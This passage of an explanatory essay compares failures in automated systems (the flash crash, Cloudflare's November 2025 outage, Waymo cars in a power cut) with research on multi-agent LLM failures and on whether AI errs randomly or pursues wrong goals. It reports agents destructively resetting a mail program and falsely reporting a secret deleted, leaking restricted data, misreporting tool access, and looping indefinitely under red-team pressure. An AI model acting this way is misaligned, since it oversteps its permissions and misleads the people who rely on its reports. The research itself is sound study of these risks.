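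The fast traders' programs therefore behaved much as they had all week, without breaking down or switching strategy, but their usual capacity was far too small for the order. This fits a theory that Kirilenko and colleagues discuss, in which a crash can happen without bad news or a malfunction. According to the theory, intermediaries cannot afford to stand ready for rare, very large sales, so extra buyers appear only once the price has fallen far enough to pay them for the risk.

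This view is compatible with most of the regulators' account, which drew partly on an early version of the same research. Other researchers emphasize different factors. One team found that the pattern of buying and selling had been abnormal for hours beforehand. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argued that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken. The data company Nanex questioned whether the big seller had pushed the price down, claiming that the seller's program only posted offers and waited for buyers. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's orders and found that half were to sell immediately at whatever price was available.

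### The Cloudflare outage

The flash crash needed no known bug in the selling program. In the second case, the bugs are easy to find.

Cloudflare runs servers around the world that sit between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web page request is to come from a bot, an automated program posing as a person. A file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model considers. Bots change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare makes a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

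On November 18, 2025, this file stopped much of that network. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. At 11:05 UTC, engineers had changed the permissions in the database that supplies the file. They meant to improve safety by making it easier to limit each user's queries and keep one bad query from affecting everyone else. The change also let users see a second set of tables underlying the ones they could already see. The query that generated the feature file requested a table's columns by the table's name without specifying a database, so it now returned columns from both sets and filled the file with duplicates.

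Cloudflare's traffic software reserved memory for at most 200 features, which had seemed ample because the model used about 60. The new file had more than 200. The software detected that the file was too long and returned an error, but it had no code to handle that error, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. Cloudflare also says the file had doubled, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference.

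Cloudflare took more than two hours to find the cause, partly because its engineers were rolling out new database permissions gradually. A query produced a bad file only if it ran on a part of the database that already had them. Every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again, a pattern that internal faults rarely produce. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' machines, happened to go down too. The engineers had recently seen a series of very large attacks and suspected another.

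An automated test caught the problem at 11:31. For the next hour and a half, the engineers focused on a storage service that seemed slow, and at 13:05 they routed that service around the failing software. By 13:37 they were confident the feature file had caused the problem. They stopped sending out new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic by using an old file.

The failure had meanwhile spread to services unrelated to bots. Cloudflare's customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed. Debugging tools added extra information to every error, and there were so many errors that this used enough processing power to slow the remaining traffic. The repair then led everyone who had been unable to log in to try again at once, which strained the login system from 14:40 to 15:30. The last services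 recovered at 17:06.

The outage also showed that the same fault can have different effects depending on the system around it. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the bad file reached both. The new version crashed, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which marks a request as almost certainly automated. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real people, while those who ignored the scores saw no effect.

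### Robotaxis in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had already designed its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

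According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A short wait is much better than a wrong guess for one car at one dark junction, but the waits become a problem when hundreds of cars ask the same group of people for confirmation.

Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline of its service during a power outage. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, but for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions where the lights were out and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55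 p.m.

A simple queueing calculation shows how a system can cope for hours and then fail quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute from cars. If requests arrive at random and the staff handle them one after another, the average time to get an answer is 1/(20 − *a*) minutes, where *a* is the number of requests arriving each minute. At 10 requests a minute, a car waits six seconds on average. At 18 it waits 30 seconds, and at 19.5 it waits two minutes. Above 20, the queue keeps growing. After 55 minutes at 25 requests a minute, 275 cars are waiting, and the last will wait almost 14 minutes.

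These numbers are invented because Waymo has not published its own, but the pattern is general. A small rise in demand barely lengthens waits while staff have time to spare, but lengthens them a great deal when staff are nearly fully occupied. A waiting car sends no further requests, which limits the queue, but it also stands in the street. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society drew attention to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. When that happens, remote staff may need to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately.

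Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the commission's rules count as needing outside help. In over 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights, including ordinary delays such as a congested merge. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reported "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" that evening, which confuses stops with cars. Its count of 63 cars that people had to retrieve fits Waymo's figures, since 63 is just under 4 percent of the 1,593 stops.

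The harm to emergency services is better evidence of how serious the event was. SFCTA reported after a city hearing in March 2026 that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

City dispatchers also had difficulty reaching Waymo. They called 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. The article reports that the mayor demanded the suspension, whereas Waymo describes it as its own response to conditions in the city.

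Waymo has not explained why requests surged at 5 p.m., five hours after the first lights failed. The sun sets at about that time in late December, so darkness or evening traffic may have made the junctions harder to judge, but this is a guess. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that mobile phone networks also failed during the power cut. In its response to the commission, Waymo blamed the number of requests and didn't mention phone networks. If poor connections also delayed the answers to requests, extra staff alone would not have solved the problem.

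Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to tell its cars that a whole district has lost power. Those changes address this particular interaction. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that holiday gridlock on July 4, 2026, kept Waymo cars idling until their batteries ran out. The trapped cars again made the congestion worse, but the queue for remote staff played no known part.

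On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its Bay Area service after cars stopped on flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled on a main road. This case is more recent but less informative, because early news reports gave no count of stops and no timeline of requests to remote staff. Perhaps the cars could not judge the depth of the water, which would be a component failure. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and that another did the same in Atlanta despite the software update that followed.

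### How much did the bugs explain?

| | Flash crash | Cloudflare | Waymo power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a bug? | None known in the selling program | Yes: an ambiguous query and an error that no code handled | None reported; the cars waited as their designers intended |
| Was there bad intent? | A spoofer was active, but his effect is uncertain | No, though engineers suspected an attack | No |
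| Which interaction was necessary? | A very large, fast sale met traders with little room to hold more; their resales probably sped it up | A permission change lengthened a file that every machine loaded within minutes | Hundreds of cars relied on the same remote staff during one power cut |
| What would have limited the damage? | A lowest price or a minimum time for the sale | Keeping the last good file when a new one failed to load | Telling all cars about the power cut, or suspending service sooner |

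Only Cloudflare's outage clearly began with a bug, and some observers blame the bug alone. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, attributed the outage to a component-level failure in the bot detector. This is partly right, since the outage would not have happened if the query had named its database or if the software had handled the error.

The outage was so large because Cloudflare sent the new file to every machine within minutes, and the ones with the new software all failed in the same way. If Cloudflare had sent the file to a single machine, the same bugs would have crashed the traffic software only there, and an engineer could have restored the old file. Cloudflare had a good reason for sending files so quickly, because a slow update leaves its customers exposed to bots for longer.

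Bugs are often present in such accidents, but they do not explain the scale of the harm. Still, removing the bug would have prevented the Cloudflare outage, and bugs are usually easier to remove than connections. In the other two cases there was no known bug to remove. Testing each car more thoroughly at a dark junction would have confirmed that it behaved as planned, and the queue would still have formed.

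These cases are better evidence about automation than about artificial intelligence. The fund's program followed a fixed rule. Cloudflare's bot detector used machine learning, but the list of inputs caused the crash, and any program that read it would have crashed too. Waymo's cars depend heavily on learned models, but the reported problem was that they kept waiting for a person. None of the three cases involved language-model agents, unlike the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were pursuing a goal.

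AI agents may add a different kind of failure. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) considers proposals to let AI agents respond first when software breaks, a job engineers now do. He regards this as a form of automatic control and argues that the agents would be among the most complex software ever built. Cloudflare's engineers misread a failing network as an attack, and an agent with permission to act could make the same mistake and act on it much faster. Hochstein studies software incidents, but his forecast has not yet been tested against recorded cases.

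### The limits of case reports

Cloudflare's engineers reasonably suspected an attack, because their network kept recovering by itself, their status page was down, and there had been recent attacks. Their suspicion looks careless, and the missing database name obvious, to anyone who has learned the cause from the second paragraph of Cloudflare's account. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that operators acted in good faith and made the best judgement they could with what they knew. They also quote an aviation saying that checklists are "written in blood", because people often add a precaution only after a disaster.

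Hindsight also makes the remedies in the table look better than they would have looked beforehand, because an investigator sees the one occasion when a precaution would have helped and seldom sees the problems it would have caused on all the others. A minimum price would have slowed the fund's sale, but it might have left the company unprotected in a real collapse. Suspending Waymo's service at the first dark traffic light would have stranded passengers in every small power cut that its cars could have handled.

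Many reports come from organisations with an interest in the result. Waymo wrote its timeline for a regulator considering new rules, and in the same document it argued that the power cut raised no safety issues for those rules to address. At the city hearing, its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were for each remote worker. Outsiders most need that ratio to judge whether the queue could form again. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

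More data would not remove every doubt about cause, because a report can establish the order of events and still leave open which of them were necessary. In the flash crash, researchers had a record of every E-mini trade, down to the second and the account, but years later they still disagreed about the cause. They could not rerun the afternoon without the fund's order, or without Sarao's, to see whether the market would still have crashed.

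Investigators also study dramatic accidents rather than uneventful days, so the smaller power cuts in which Waymo's confirmations worked have left almost no public record. Even the December figures show only roughly how often the cars failed. Waymo's fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so if all 1,593 long stops had happened at such junctions, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. The true rate was lower because some stops had other causes, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

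Counting the times when nothing went wrong would help only somewhat in estimating the risk of failure. A program that makes a file every five minutes makes about 105,000 in a year. If all of them load safely, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that the chance of a bad file is below three divided by the number of files, or about one in 35,000. The calculation assumes that next year's files are made under the same conditions as last year's. After Cloudflare engineers changed the database permissions at 11:05, the earlier files could no longer be used to estimate the risk from the next one.

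## What happens when language-model agents work together under test?

Unlike accident investigators, researchers who test AI agents can run the same task again with one thing changed. They can give it to a single agent, then to a team, and count how often each fails. Before they attribute any difference to interactions, they need to know how often a team would fail from its members' ordinary mistakes alone.

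Suppose five agents each do one part of a job, each gets its part wrong 5 percent of the time, and the job needs every part. If the errors are independent, all five succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774, so the team fails 22.6 percent of the time, about 4.5 times one agent's rate. This higher rate isn't emergent, because anyone can calculate it from the agents' error rates. A checker that catches three quarters of the errors lowers each agent's rate to 1.25 percent and the team's to 6.1 percent.

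The figure of 4.5 compares the failure rate of a whole job with that of one of its five parts. A single agent that did all five parts, with the same chance of error at each, would also fail 22.6 percent of the time. Dividing the work raises the chance of failure only if it adds errors, for instance when one agent misreads another's message. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model often make the same errors. A fair experiment therefore gives one agent and a team the same whole task and the same resources.

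### One agent against a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In an "independent" team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divided the task and checked the results. In the third kind, agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct messages between the other agents. The researchers tested 260 configurations, all with the same tools and instructions and with matched computing budgets.

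| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8 percent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent of tasks. Averaged over all tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but some did much better and others much worse. The last two rows used only 20 tasks per configuration, too few for a change of a few percent to be reliable.

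Records of the runs suggest why the results differ so much. In the financial tasks, one agent could study a company's regulatory filings while another read news and a third estimated the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and ran out of room to analyze them in depth. Making an item in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up a budget that the single agent devoted to the task.

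Some of that loss comes from the fixed budget. A company that let a team of agents spend more than a single agent might see a smaller loss, at a higher price. That price would rise quickly as the team grows. Kim and colleagues found that doubling the number of agents roughly tripled the number of turns they took.

They also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set used to check it. The statistical support is weaker, because configurations tested on the same tasks tend to have similar results. After a correction for this, the interaction between a single agent's score and team size was no longer significant.

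### Did teams make 17 times as many errors?

Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for teams whose agents worked independently and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent. In their account, individual mistakes cascaded to the final output in the independent teams, while a coordinator intercepted them.

The factor of 17.2 is a "trace-level" estimate, based on the text of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks, because single agents failed 53.4 percent of tasks on average, and a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times that failure rate. At the task level, Kim and colleagues divide a team's failure rate by the single agent's and get about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall averages give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for teams with a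 coordinator. The ratio in the small example above could reach 4.5 because its agents started with an error rate of only 5 percent.

The trace-level measure is also hard to interpret. Independent teams have the highest score, 17.2, for work caused by coordination failures, even though their agents exchange no messages and the paper's own breakdown of errors shows no coordination failures for them. The score may mostly reflect several agents repeating errors that nobody corrects.

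Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict success rates from 19 properties of the language model, the task and the team. On configurations held back from the fit, it accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373). A simpler version with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own. The full model was better at choosing among designs, and picked the best of the five for 87 percent of the held-back configurations, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

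The experiment supports using a coordinator as a check on errors in some kinds of work, but not the general claim that teams of agents multiply failures many times over.

### Sorting failures by cause

A success rate doesn't show whether a run failed because of a bad handover between agents or a bad answer from one of them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of failure in more than 1,600 traces, which are records of everything the agents wrote and did during a run. The traces came from seven frameworks for building agent teams, including ChatDev, whose agents play the roles in a small software company.

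Human experts read 150 traces without a fixed list of categories, named the failures they saw, and merged and refined the names into 14 failure modes. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the full collection. Of the failures recorded, 44.2 percent were system design failures, such as an agent that repeats steps or fails to stop when it should. Another 32.3 percent were classed as inter-agent misalignment, and 23.5 percent came from missing or faulty checks on the work.

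The middle figure overstates how much went wrong between agents. It includes 13.2 points for cases in which an agent's action didn't match its own stated reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without those cases, 19.1 percent of the failures occurred between agents, such as when one agent ignored another's input. A broader count that included all the failures of checking would reach 42.6 percent, because a missing check lets one agent's error reach the next. Failures of design are harder to classify. Leveson would treat a missing stopping rule as a constraint that nobody imposed on the system, even if only one agent ran on too long.

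*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three runs in which agents had to produce a joint estimate of a probability. In one, criticism from its peers led an agent to abandon a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the last gave a confident answer although nobody had checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint even though they interpreted the question differently, a failure that doesn't fit neatly into any of the 14 modes.

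Such percentages depend on judgments about the cause of each failure, and careful readers often disagree about those causes. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified the agent and step responsible for each failure. Their agreement before discussion was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) used a stricter standard, under which annotators had to name every applicable category, the main one and the exact place of the failure. A fourth annotator made the final decision after seeing the first three annotators' work. All three had fully matched that decision in only 35 percent of 536 cases, and none had in 19 percent.

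Some failures also go unlabeled. *MASIF* (2026) reused 1,048 of the traces from Cemri and colleagues, leaving out those that could not be reproduced or whose outcomes could not be verified. It added 780 other traces and used a language model to mark failures within each run. Two people who audited 45 of the traces found 21 more failures, only five of which both had spotted. A share such as 19.1 percent could therefore change by many percentage points with different readers or definitions.

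### Agents that hold different information

The frameworks that Cemri and colleagues studied mostly give agents a common goal and often a shared workspace. Communication failures should be more common when each agent knows something the others don't. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports failed runs on puzzles such as mazes and seating plans. Many of its labels describe agents acting on information or passing it along without confirming it, such as by moving without checking the layout with a partner or stating counts that nobody had verified. Four expert annotators agreed only modestly (0.40) on which runs failed because the agents had not established the facts, so the label frequencies are rough.

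Companies already want agents that can deal with other companies' agents in situations where much of the information is private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs of 488 such scenarios, including legal work, customer service, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent represented a person or organisation and worked in a sealed environment with its own documents, tools and passwords. Agents could look up the others in a directory and send them messages, and none could finish the task alone. They ran on recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

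Whether an agent contacted its peers depended mainly on how the experimenters worded the task. If the instructions named the agent that held a missing document, the lead agent messaged it. Otherwise, the lead agent often contacted nobody, even though it had the full directory. One agent on an antitrust case wrote that an expert report had not been provided, although a colleague it had never contacted had the report. Other lead agents filed the finished work while their questions to colleagues were still unanswered, and this happened more often in larger teams.

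The agents also trusted one another's claims. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to check a peer's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. In one case, an agent reported that it had no access to a web page because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have retrieved the page through its command line. The other agents accepted this answer, and none tried again.

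Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the system itself does the checking. If the task needs every member's contribution, the system is even less reliable than that, because any one error makes the whole task fail. If four agents each err 5 percent of the time, a fifth errs 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the system will fail about 35 percent of the time.

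The 20 failure modes derived from these runs fall into four groups: finding and using peers, keeping records consistent, checking claims, and acting properly for the party an agent represents. The scenarios are a diagnostic tool, and in some of them agents are pitted against each other or one is instructed to hide evidence, so the runs don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary business.

### Five failures in a simulated company

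A company rule can also apply across several agents when each sees only its own part of the work. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five small simulated workplaces around such rules and analysed 1,158 runs with ten models in each workplace. In the simplest workplace, five service agents, including support and billing, may each compensate an unhappy customer up to the agent's own limit. The company also caps total compensation for one customer at $40 a quarter. If one agent pays $25 and another pays $20, both payments can be within the agents' own limits even though the total is $5 over the cap.

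| What the company needed | What went wrong | All models | GPT-5.6 Terra | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compensation under the cap | Payments added up to more | 78% | 33% | 0 of 20 |
| A correct cause for an incident | Reviewer blamed a supplier on the false word of a vice president | 20% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| An accurate email about a discount | Email misstated whether the company had approved it or submitted it for approval | 25% | 13% | 3 of 20 |
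| Restricted data kept from unauthorised staff | A specialist agent's data reached the person asking | 78% | 67% | 0 of 20 |
| The right reviewer for a contract | The contract went to a reviewer without the relevant policy | 62% | 17% | 0 of 20 |

In the discount case, a mistake formed as information passed from agent to agent. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that he personally leaned towards an 18 percent discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary dropped that qualification, the customer database recorded the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the company had approved it. Each step changed the information only slightly. Later agents also corrected errors. Wrong information appeared during a handover in 96 runs, but it did not reach the customer in 60 of them.

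In the second workplace, reviewers wrongly blamed a supplier in 20 percent of runs when a false claim about it came from a vice president with power over them, against 1.7 percent when the same claim came from an intern. They also opened fewer of the records that would have disproved the claim when it came from the vice president. A follow-up with 48 runs tested the effects of the job title and the power separately. Power appeared to raise the error rate by 25 percentage points and the title alone to lower it slightly, but with so few runs, these differences could be due to chance.

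Ma and colleagues then used AI agents to find where each process failed, change the process and review the change. One repair sent the requester's permissions with each request for data. Another added an independent check of the evidence before a reviewer's finding became official. The models doing the work stayed the same. In 100 new runs, the failure that each repair targeted occurred three times.

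That result is encouraging but limited. The new runs used a single model, so the gap between the pooled rates and the last column reflects both the repairs and that model's own strengths. Zero failures in 20 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 15 percent, by the same rule that applied to Cloudflare's files. A new inspection of the repaired workplaces produced 30 reports of other problems. Ma and colleagues judged 14 to be related interaction risks, 14 operational failures and two unproven leads. They designed the workplaces to make these failures possible, so none of the rates is an estimate for real companies.

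### Ordinary requests and attacks

Simulated workplaces leave out most of what surrounds a deployed agent, including strangers who want to misuse it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents real email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and broad control of their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper describes 11 cases. Most agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

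Most of the harm came from deliberate pressure. People with no authority over the agents obtained private correspondence and personal data, filled an owner's mail storage, or used false identities. One researcher blamed an agent for a real breach of privacy, and it offered larger and larger concessions until it agreed to leave the server. These were cases of misuse, but they relied on a weakness in the surrounding system, which gave the agents no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow. The agents resisted some attempts, for example by refusing to help forge an email.

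In the best-known case, which involved no deception, a researcher who did not own the agents told two of them, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. During that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled task to keep checking for new messages indefinitely. Like the two booksellers' programs, the agents were in a feedback loop, and neither had a rule for stopping.

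Shapira and colleagues set up this loop on purpose, but somebody could give the same instruction in good faith, and a filter for malicious requests would not block it. In an earlier false alarm, an owner shut down one of two agents that seemed to be caught in an endless exchange, when in fact a person had been prompting them every few messages. In a milder attempt at a loop, a researcher asked Ash to watch for changed files until nothing changed, and the task ended properly after about three minutes.

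In another case, a researcher asked Ash and Flux to compare notes on their projects. The chat server showed Flux its own messages, labelled with its user identity, and Flux thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it, and Flux sorted out the confusion in about six minutes. The chat server and the agent's message reader each worked, but nobody had made sure that an agent could recognise its own posts.

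A third case falls between ordinary use and attack. A researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after repeated requests and a confirmation it reset its whole local mail program. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the mail provider's server. The reset also cut off Ash's access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the program by hand. The missing tool, the researcher's persistence and the agent's poor judgement all contributed.

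Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not measuring failure rates. Many of the 11 cases involved just one agent and the people around it, so they are better evidence about agents with broad permissions than about teams of agents.

### Weak agents or weak connections?

In teams with a common goal, most failures seem to begin as one agent's ordinary mistake, and the team's design affects whether the team catches it. In the strict count by Cemri and colleagues, 19 percent of failures arose between agents. Kim and colleagues found that coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicts over who does what, occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent in teams with a coordinator and 3.2 percent in teams that debated. The rate of numerical errors was 18.3 percent in both. Only the most elaborate design, with a coordinator and side conversations, had a high rate of coordination failures,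 12.4 percent.

The studies of private information and company rules found many more failures between agents, but their designers had chosen situations that depend on interactions. Even there, a failure can be both a component failure and an interaction failure. In the compensation test, the service agents had the company's policy and could look up earlier payments, so paying without checking suggests a component failure. But the same unchecked payment would have been harmless if no other agent had already paid, so the damage depended on what the other agents had done. The first description suggests an agent that always checks, and the second suggests a payment system that blocks payments that would exceed the cap.

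The repairs that Ma and colleagues tested show that the second kind of remedy can work without better models. The repairs do not prove that the agents were sound, because a barrier also protects a system against a weak agent.

Better models help with plain compounding. If each of the five agents in the first example erred 1 percent of the time instead of 5, the team would fail 4.9 percent of the time instead of 22.6. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every arrangement. The traces behind the 19 percent figure came from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so today's share could be different, and possibly higher. Suppose a team fails 40 times in 100 runs, and 8 of those failures arise between agents. If a better model removes 24 of the other 32 failures but none of the 8, the team fails only 16 times, but half of those failures arise between agents.

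Evidence is mixed on whether better models reduce failures between agents. GPT-5.6 Terra had below-average failure rates in all five simulated workplaces. But in the workplace with restricted data, it disclosed some of that data in six of nine runs, compared with three for the older GPT-5.5 and one for Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest model tested. With nine runs per model, chance could explain the gap between the two GPT models, and Llama may have disclosed little because it retrieved little. No model was safest in all five workplaces, and a model's rank in one workplace poorly predicted its rank in another.

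Shekkizhar and colleagues used some of the strongest models available in 2026, but none went back to a source to check a peer's claim. The specialist agents in the restricted-data test could also have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but none did in 90 runs.

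## Do AI systems fail by accident or by pursuing the wrong goal?

Most of the agents that did harm in the team experiments seemed careless or confused. Many researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI worry more about a system that competently pursues a goal its developers did not want and works around anyone who gets in its way. AI disasters will look like industrial accidents if carelessness and confusion are the more common causes, but more like the work of an opponent if competent pursuit of the wrong goal is.

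Running the same task many times should help distinguish accidents from the pursuit of a wrong goal. A system that fails by accident will fail differently from one run to the next and will often succeed on a second try. A system with a wrong goal will keep producing the same unwanted result, and will look for another way to reach it if somebody blocks the first. But a repeated failure does not prove that the system is pursuing a goal. Cloudflare's faulty file would have caused the same crash every time, because the flaw was always there.

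### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance's share of the total error. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes have no consistent direction.

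For programming tasks, they ran a set of tests on the model's code and scored each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. If the code passes a test with probability *p*, its average squared error on that test is 1 − p. Bias² contributes (1 − p)² of that error, and variance contributes p(1 − p). Here are three imaginary models on a task with two tests.

| Model | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
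|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | never | always | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | half the time | half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A and B fail equally often, but only A always fails in the same way. C fails a fifth as often as B but has the highest incoherence, because incoherence depends on the mix of errors and not on how many there are.

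### Longer runs, larger models

The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed real software bugs, and responded to safety questions on subjects such as being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

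Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, for every model and kind of task. Long reasoning usually means the question is hard, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much less consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both the easy and the hardest questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

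The same thing happened more clearly in an artificial test with small models trained to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models grew, they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

Averaging four answers cuts the variance to a quarter of that of a single answer, so a model with equal bias² and variance would go from an incoherence of 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging helps little once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

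From these results, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They make an exception for goals that developers trained for but chose badly. Errors from such goals hardly arose in their tasks, which had clear right answers. But when the training goal is wrong, they expect these errors could come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds.

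One proposed explanation is that random errors build up over a long run unless something corrects them. Consistent errors also build up, and in a simple model they do so faster. Suppose each step adds a random error with variance 1 and a constant bias of 0.1. After 10 steps, the variance is 10 and the squared bias is 1, so incoherence is 0.91. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000 and the squared bias is 10,000, so incoherence falls to 0.09. Real agents may not behave like this, but a trend measured on short tasks could reverse on very long ones.

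### Objections to the study

Much of the dispute that followed was about the word "incoherence". In ordinary speech, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or cannot stick to a plan. Critics pointed out that by the study's measure, a broken model that gives one wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while an excellent model whose rare errors are random is highly incoherent, even though it might be better than any person at achieving its goals.

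One of the researchers agreed that the term had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The researcher also listed things the study had not measured, including whether the errors within a single run resemble each other. The team revised the paper and its blog post, and conceded that it had claimed too much about alignment in places, especially in the post.

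Critics also thought the original summary was selective about the effect of model size. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, incoherence fell as size increased for four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only for the hardest. In reply, one of the researchers pointed to two other settings in which more capable systems were less coherent. One was the artificial search, and the other was a survey in which some people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. The researcher concluded only that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent. That seems fair, though neither a toy problem nor a survey of opinions is much evidence about a powerful AI model.

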